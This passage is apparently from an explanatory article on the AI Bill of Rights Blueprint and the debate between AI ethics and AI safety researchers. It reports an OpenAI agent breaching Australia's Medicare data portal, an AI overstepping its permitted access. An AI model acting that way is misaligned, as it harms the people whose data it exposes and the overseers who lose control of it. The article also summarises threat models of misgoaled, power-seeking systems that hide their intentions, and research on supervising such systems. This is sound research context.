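Friedler did not respond to this objection at the event. Venkatasubramanian acknowledged to Hendrix that police technology raised well-known concerns and had very little governance, without defending the exemption. Yu and Greco both guessed that the exemption was due to political resistance.

Others worried that the Blueprint was hostile to technology and would burden companies. Venkatasubramanian recalled hearing this inside the government and compared the protections to seat belts, which let people drive faster safely. Friedler added that good software companies already test and monitor their products, though checking for unequal effects would be new to many of them and can be hard to do well.

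The seat belt comparison is only partly fair, because governments require carmakers to fit seat belts. Under a voluntary standard, a company that skips testing saves money and reaches the market before a rival that pays for it. Nelson later said that some companies privately want regulation for this reason. The comparison, offered in reply to the complaint about burden, therefore makes the Blueprint's lack of legal force look more serious.

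### From blueprint to rules, and back

For a while, the federal government made parts of the Blueprint binding on itself. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 cited the document and told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, to write rules for their use of AI. OMB's rules, issued in March 2024, required agencies to assess and test any AI that could affect people's rights or safety, monitor it, look for discrimination, and in many cases offer notice and a human review. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system unless it got an extension or waiver. The rules covered many uses in law enforcement but not national security systems.

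In *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI*, Nelson, by then at the Center for American Progress, said the administration had "turned that blueprint into a foundation". The OMB rules governed federal agencies, not the states, so they would not have helped the plaintiffs in Arkansas much.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and OMB replaced the rules that April. The new rules keep the more technical protections for what OMB calls high-impact AI: testing, impact assessments, monitoring and a way to appeal. They drop the separate duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, which was the protection closest to Just Tech's original emphasis.

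Some states have passed laws with protections similar to the Blueprint's. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and has barred uses that discriminate. In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law on decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other services, with rights to an explanation and an appeal, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and criticized Colorado's, saying it might force AI models to give false answers. The state laws also draw on older civil rights and consumer law, so their resemblance to the Blueprint does not by itself show that legislators borrowed from it.

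In Congress, the closest match to the Blueprint is the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Edward Markey first introduced in 2024. It would ban discriminatory algorithms in important decisions and require independent checks of algorithms before and after companies deploy them. Congress has not passed it, and AI bills of any kind have moved slowly. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 had cleared committee by September 2026 but none had reached the House floor.

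Nelson now leads a lab on science, technology and social values at the Institute for Advanced Study. In the 2026 conversation, Nelson called the Blueprint "civic infrastructure" that had changed what people expect from automated systems, and said that schools and a Harvard Business School case study use it. These uses show that people still read the document, but testing whether it changed expectations would require comparing public opinion before and after its release.

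### How the frontier AI bills differ

The major proposals in Congress in late 2026, by contrast, mainly aim to prevent catastrophes from frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), written for the news site Transformer, compares three of them. None of the three is law, and the SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft.

| | Which systems it covers | What the government could do |
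|---|---|---|
| The Blueprint | Automated systems that could meaningfully affect rights, opportunities or access to critical services | Nothing new, as it is advisory |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Test models inside companies, set safety standards, block release and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Refuse the approval that a developer would need before release |
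| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Advanced models | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have focused on "the handful of companies" at the forefront of AI, in the words of a sponsor quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Blueprint, by contrast, could apply to thousands of employers, landlords, hospitals and public agencies.

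The Arkansas algorithm, a 16-page set of sorting rules, would fall outside all three bills. It was not advanced, but it could do great harm to a person who needed help getting out of bed. If a state instead used a frontier model to assign hours of care, the bills would subject the model to checks for serious dangers, but it could pass those checks and still give a disabled person too few hours.

The Blueprint's protections deal with how a system treats the people it affects, and offer little guidance on a model that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. Even where a danger clearly falls within its scope, the Blueprint gives no official the power to stop a release.

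A country could adopt both kinds of rule, and the three bills allow this because none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. That could give some injured people a claim in court, which the Blueprint did not do, but it would not help someone whose care a state agency cut on purpose with a simple formula.

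## The dispute with AI safety over which harms come first, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, leading AI scientists and company executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

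Many people who worked on present harms, the kind that Just Tech funds people to study, objected to both. The editors of *Nature* wrote in an editorial that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" (threats to humanity's survival) "are not constructive", a line quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*.

### The objection that extinction warnings distract

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the main objection to AI safety the distraction argument. The argument is that talent, funding and attention are limited, so devoting them to an unlikely future disaster takes them away from people already harmed, such as someone jailed because of a false face match. Roytburg and Miller describe the result as "deferred justice", because people suffering now have to wait while others deal with a speculative threat.

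Critics also suspect the motives behind the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, summarize the complaint that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and favors rules for future models that would not restrict today's products. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, record a related charge that elites worry about extinction because few other AI harms would affect them. Such motives may explain why a warning gets attention, but they don't determine whether it is true.

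Some critics accept that the danger could be real but disagree about where it comes from. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and the AI researchers Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan responded to the May statement together. According to MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, they argued that the threat comes from the people in a position to control AI, and that the best protection is research on better-understood risks from concrete systems. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) also take long-term risks seriously but object to building policy around superintelligence.

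### The case for working on catastrophe early

People who work on present harms usually start from a harm that has already happened. Arkansas cut disabled people's care, lawyers sued, and the state had to adopt its rule properly. Nobody could correct an extinction afterwards, so people have to work on severe and irreversible harms before they have a case to study. The larger the possible loss, the smaller the chance needed to justify that work. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction from human-level AI at 5 percent. Expert opinion about an unprecedented event is weak evidence, but even a tenth of that figure would justify a lot of research.

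*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025) outlines how such a disaster might happen. As systems become more capable, they will pursue longer-term goals with less supervision. Training may give them the wrong goals, for example because developers reward something easy to measure instead of what they want. Resources help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal might try to acquire power that people need to keep.

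There is also a practical reason to start early. Developers now train models partly by having people judge their answers, which stops working once a model does things its supervisors can't check. Researchers are looking for ways to supervise systems that know more than they do. In one proposal, two AI systems debate and a person judges who won. To test such a method, researchers can choose a task at which the model is better than its supervisor but worse than an expert, then ask the expert whether the supervision worked. They need to run these tests while experts can still outdo the model.

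The weak point of this case is that anyone can imagine a terrible disaster, so safety researchers also have to show that this one is plausible and that work done today would make it less likely. Bristow and colleagues see disagreement about the probability of uncontrollable AI as one of the main differences between the camps, since people on the ethics side tend to think it negligible for the foreseeable future. They say the camps also differ in values, because safety researchers tend to count the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are already worst off. Two people who agree on the probability could therefore still disagree about how to spend the money.

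### "AI safety on whose terms?"

Lazar and Nelson published an article with this title in *Science* in July 2023, after Nelson had left the White House. The UK had just invested £100 million in a taskforce on advanced AI models and was planning a safety summit. Major AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their current systems.

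Lazar and Nelson called the technical agenda that dominated AI safety inadequate. In a passage reproduced in MediaWell's *AI safety on whose terms?*, they argued that only a sociotechnical approach "can truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI". This approach treats a technology and the people, institutions and incentives around it as one system. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarizes the questions they thought the technical agenda could not answer: what accountability society needs from AI companies, and how to govern a technology that could transform society.

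For example, a technical test might check whether a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon. Researchers doing a sociotechnical study would also ask who chose what the model should refuse, and whether the company would delay a profitable launch if the model failed. Whether the company would delay matters even to someone who cares only about extinction risk, because a company can ignore a test result.

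The phrase "potential dangers" indicates that Lazar and Nelson wanted to change how people pursue safety while still addressing future risks. That November, Lazar helped organize a meeting at Stanford that brought together safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, reported that Lazar concluded the best hope was to combine "deep technical work" with an equally strong understanding of incentives and power.

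Some safety researchers agree. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) cite Lazar and Nelson and propose ways to extend safety research along these lines. Their coauthors include the AI safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, posted on a forum for alignment researchers, argues more bluntly that technical safety work does not automatically help humanity, because the outcome depends on who uses the results and how.

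### Thick alignment

Nelson developed the criticism in a lecture at Oxford in October 2023, introducing the term "thick alignment". The term adapts the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's idea of thick description, which he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's example, two boys each close one eye, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A thin description covers only the movement, which is the same for both boys, while a thick description includes what the movement means and so distinguishes them.

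Thin alignment is the technical work of encoding values into an AI system. Nelson defined thick alignment as sociotechnical analysis of AI that uses description and context, including use cases, incentives, power and meaning. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, Nelson said that such analyses "both reflect and constitute human values". On this view, people partly work out what they value while deciding what a system should do, so engineers can't simply look up those values and program them in.

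In the 2026 conversation with Green, Nelson applied thick alignment to chatbots. A company may test a chatbot, find that it gives fairly reliable answers and consider it aligned. People then use it for therapy or companionship, and Nelson said that some young people's attachments to chatbots had led to self-harm or suicide. Under thick alignment, developers would expect lonely people to confide in something that answers them. Before release, they might ask how the chatbot should behave after hours of intimate conversation, or whether the company earns more when people can't stop talking to it.

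Nelson's model for this kind of foresight is the Human Genome Project, which had a research program on its ethical, legal and social implications. Nelson and Green discussed how, when a Chinese scientist later edited human genomes, years of debate had prepared the international community to condemn it almost immediately. Nelson acknowledged that the debate had not prevented the experiment. Companion chatbots may be a harder case, because many people enjoy them and early discussion might not produce agreement.

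Nelson called alignment "much too narrow a response to the challenges that we face with AI". In 2023, Nelson founded a working group on AI policy with colleagues from Google DeepMind. Its members include people who worry about existential risk and people who work on present harms.

Nelson is more dismissive of the scenario in which AI turns against humanity. In BigDATAwire's *People to Watch 2025* (2025), Nelson called it "an industry talking point" and said that many of its promoters stand to profit from unrestricted development. Nelson also said in the interview that there was no need to trade safety against progress. Nelson therefore supports safety as a goal, but doubts one of the main reasons many safety researchers entered the field. A profit motive doesn't show that the promoters are wrong, and the signatories of the May 2023 statement included scientists as well as executives.

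### Why agreement is not enough

Safety researchers can reply that consulting more people does not ensure that a capable model will do what those people agreed on. Bristow and colleagues report their worry that there is not yet a way to ensure that an AI system's goals are compatible with humanity's.

Suppose patients, parents and doctors agree that a companion chatbot must direct a suicidal user to a human counselor. The developer still has to train the model to do so, including late in a long conversation or when the user asks it not to. Someone also has to find out whether it will behave the same way after release as it did in testing. A better consultation would improve the instruction but would solve neither problem.

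The reply does not refute Nelson's point, because someone would still have to decide what a perfectly obedient model should obey. Bristow and colleagues note that people's stated preferences can differ from their interests, and that disadvantaged people sometimes learn to expect too little. A chatbot that gave them exactly what they asked for could be aligned in the technical sense and still serve them badly.

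### Do extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms?

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 3,000 people split equally between the US and the UK, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the risks.

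These are the effects of the extinction headlines on ratings of present harms. The adjusted p-value indicates how easily chance alone could produce a difference that large, after correcting for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating of present harms | Study and scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | Study 1, out of 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
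| AI's capability to cause them | Study 3, out of 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Study 3, out of 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Study 2, out of 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Study 3, out of 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | Study 2, out of 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | Study 3, out of 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

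The only clear effect was an increase in concern. The drop of 0.42 points in Study 2 is consistent with distraction, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make the public stop caring about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about the original complaint, which concerned money, researchers' careers and lawmakers' time as well as public opinion. A foundation with a fixed budget must choose between grants even if its staff care about both problems. Bristow and colleagues note that people on the safety side dispute whether their field gets the larger share. A better test would compare what funders and legislatures did before and after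 2023.

Evidence also suggests that people who want stricter AI rules have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilized the public for long, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

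### How rarely the two fields work together

Roytburg and Miller measured the divide among researchers. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. By keyword, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. The near-equal totals suggest that safety had not displaced ethics at these conferences, though totals for the whole period might not show a recent shift.

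They then mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors who had at least two of the papers. Of the collaborations, 83.1 percent stayed within one camp, and 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the camps. Much of the contact depends on a small number of people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors from the map, the share of collaborations within a camp rose to 89.7 percent.

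The researchers may be less divided than the headline figure suggests. Judged by the same keywords, 51 percent of the authors on the map had published work that touched both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also did not compare the two fields with other neighboring fields, such as computer vision and language processing, where most people may also write with close colleagues. They counted only conference papers, so their data would not include Noble's and Benjamin's books or most of what Just Tech publishes.

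### Should "safety" cover every harm?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose to remove the boundary. They argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Bias and breaches of privacy would then be safety concerns just as much as AI-assisted terrorism or a system that escapes control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that many safety researchers already define their field this broadly but in practice treat work on bias as marginal.

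They expect that funders would judge each project on its merits, and that policymakers who asked for safety experts would also hear from people who study discrimination. But a shared name would not help a funder compare a small chance of catastrophe with a certain injury to a few thousand people, and the disagreements about probability and values would continue within the larger field.

Brian Chen of Data & Society, by contrast, warns in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) that if every complaint becomes a safety problem, activists may be left asking for audits and risk reports when they want to challenge surveillance or workers' loss of power. Chen takes a precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account of the Truman administration, which described protection of Black Americans from white mobs as a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made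 police violence seem legitimate as long as it followed procedure, and turned reform toward modernizing the police.

The federal AI rules of 2025, which kept testing but dropped the duty to look for discrimination, resemble what Chen feared. But a new administration with different politics explains the change more simply than the word "safety" does, and the Biden administration had put both kinds of protection in one set of rules. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, sees some value in the word's vagueness, because groups that understand it differently can work together without first agreeing on what it means.

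### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not learn about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach", November 2026).

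The breach fits both of the supposedly separate categories, present harms and AI safety risks. It had already happened, and it involved a public service that most Australians depend on. An AI system also gained access it should not have had, which is a central concern of AI safety.

An ethics researcher would ask whose information was at risk and why the government did not hear about the breach for three months. A safety researcher would ask why the agent broke in and whether a more capable one could do the same on a larger scale. Australia needs both sets of answers, because better training might have kept the agent out but would not have ensured prompt reporting, and a strict reporting rule would not have stopped the agent.

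The incident makes it harder to treat misbehaving AI as purely a future problem. However, it is only slight evidence for the extinction scenario, since the damage was small and an agent can overstep its limits without turning against people. Nelson's "talking point" remark was about the extinction scenario, so the breach does not refute it.

### What Just Tech has published

Just Tech has published at least one essay directly about extinction warnings, *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026). It compares them with religious stories about the end of the world, in which a prophet warns of a catastrophe, humanity comes close to destruction, and a savior brings paradise. In the AI version, the savior is the researcher who solves alignment. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses and concludes that the AI warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient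 anxieties".

The comparison may help explain the warnings' appeal, but a prediction can resemble a prophecy and still be right. Thelot describes the argument that a superintelligent system might pursue a harmless-looking goal destructively and hide its intentions, but does not say which step is wrong. The essay is stronger on who would benefit if the technology worked. Thelot cites face recognition that misidentifies Black and brown people and hiring software that excludes disabled applicants, and doubts that the builders of such systems would share a utopia fairly. Lazar and Nelson similarly asked whose terms define safety, but they used the question to argue for broader safety research.

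Another contributor's essay, *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025), is closer to Nelson's chatbot example. Neville interviewed volunteers at Crisis Text Line, a US service for people in distress. Some were using ChatGPT on their own initiative to look up advice, and one pasted in parts of real conversations to get suggestions for a reply. A safety test of ChatGPT's answers would not have uncovered this breach of confidence, because the problem was how the volunteer used it. The interviews can't establish how common the practice is, and Neville does not present the essay as an application of Nelson's ideas.

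Neither essay studies how to align or control advanced AI, and both give their authors' views, not the program's. In November 2026, all four pieces featured on Just Tech's front page were about labor, including an excerpt from Posada's forthcoming book on data workers. MediaWell, a separate SSRC platform, lists Lazar and Nelson's article and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025).
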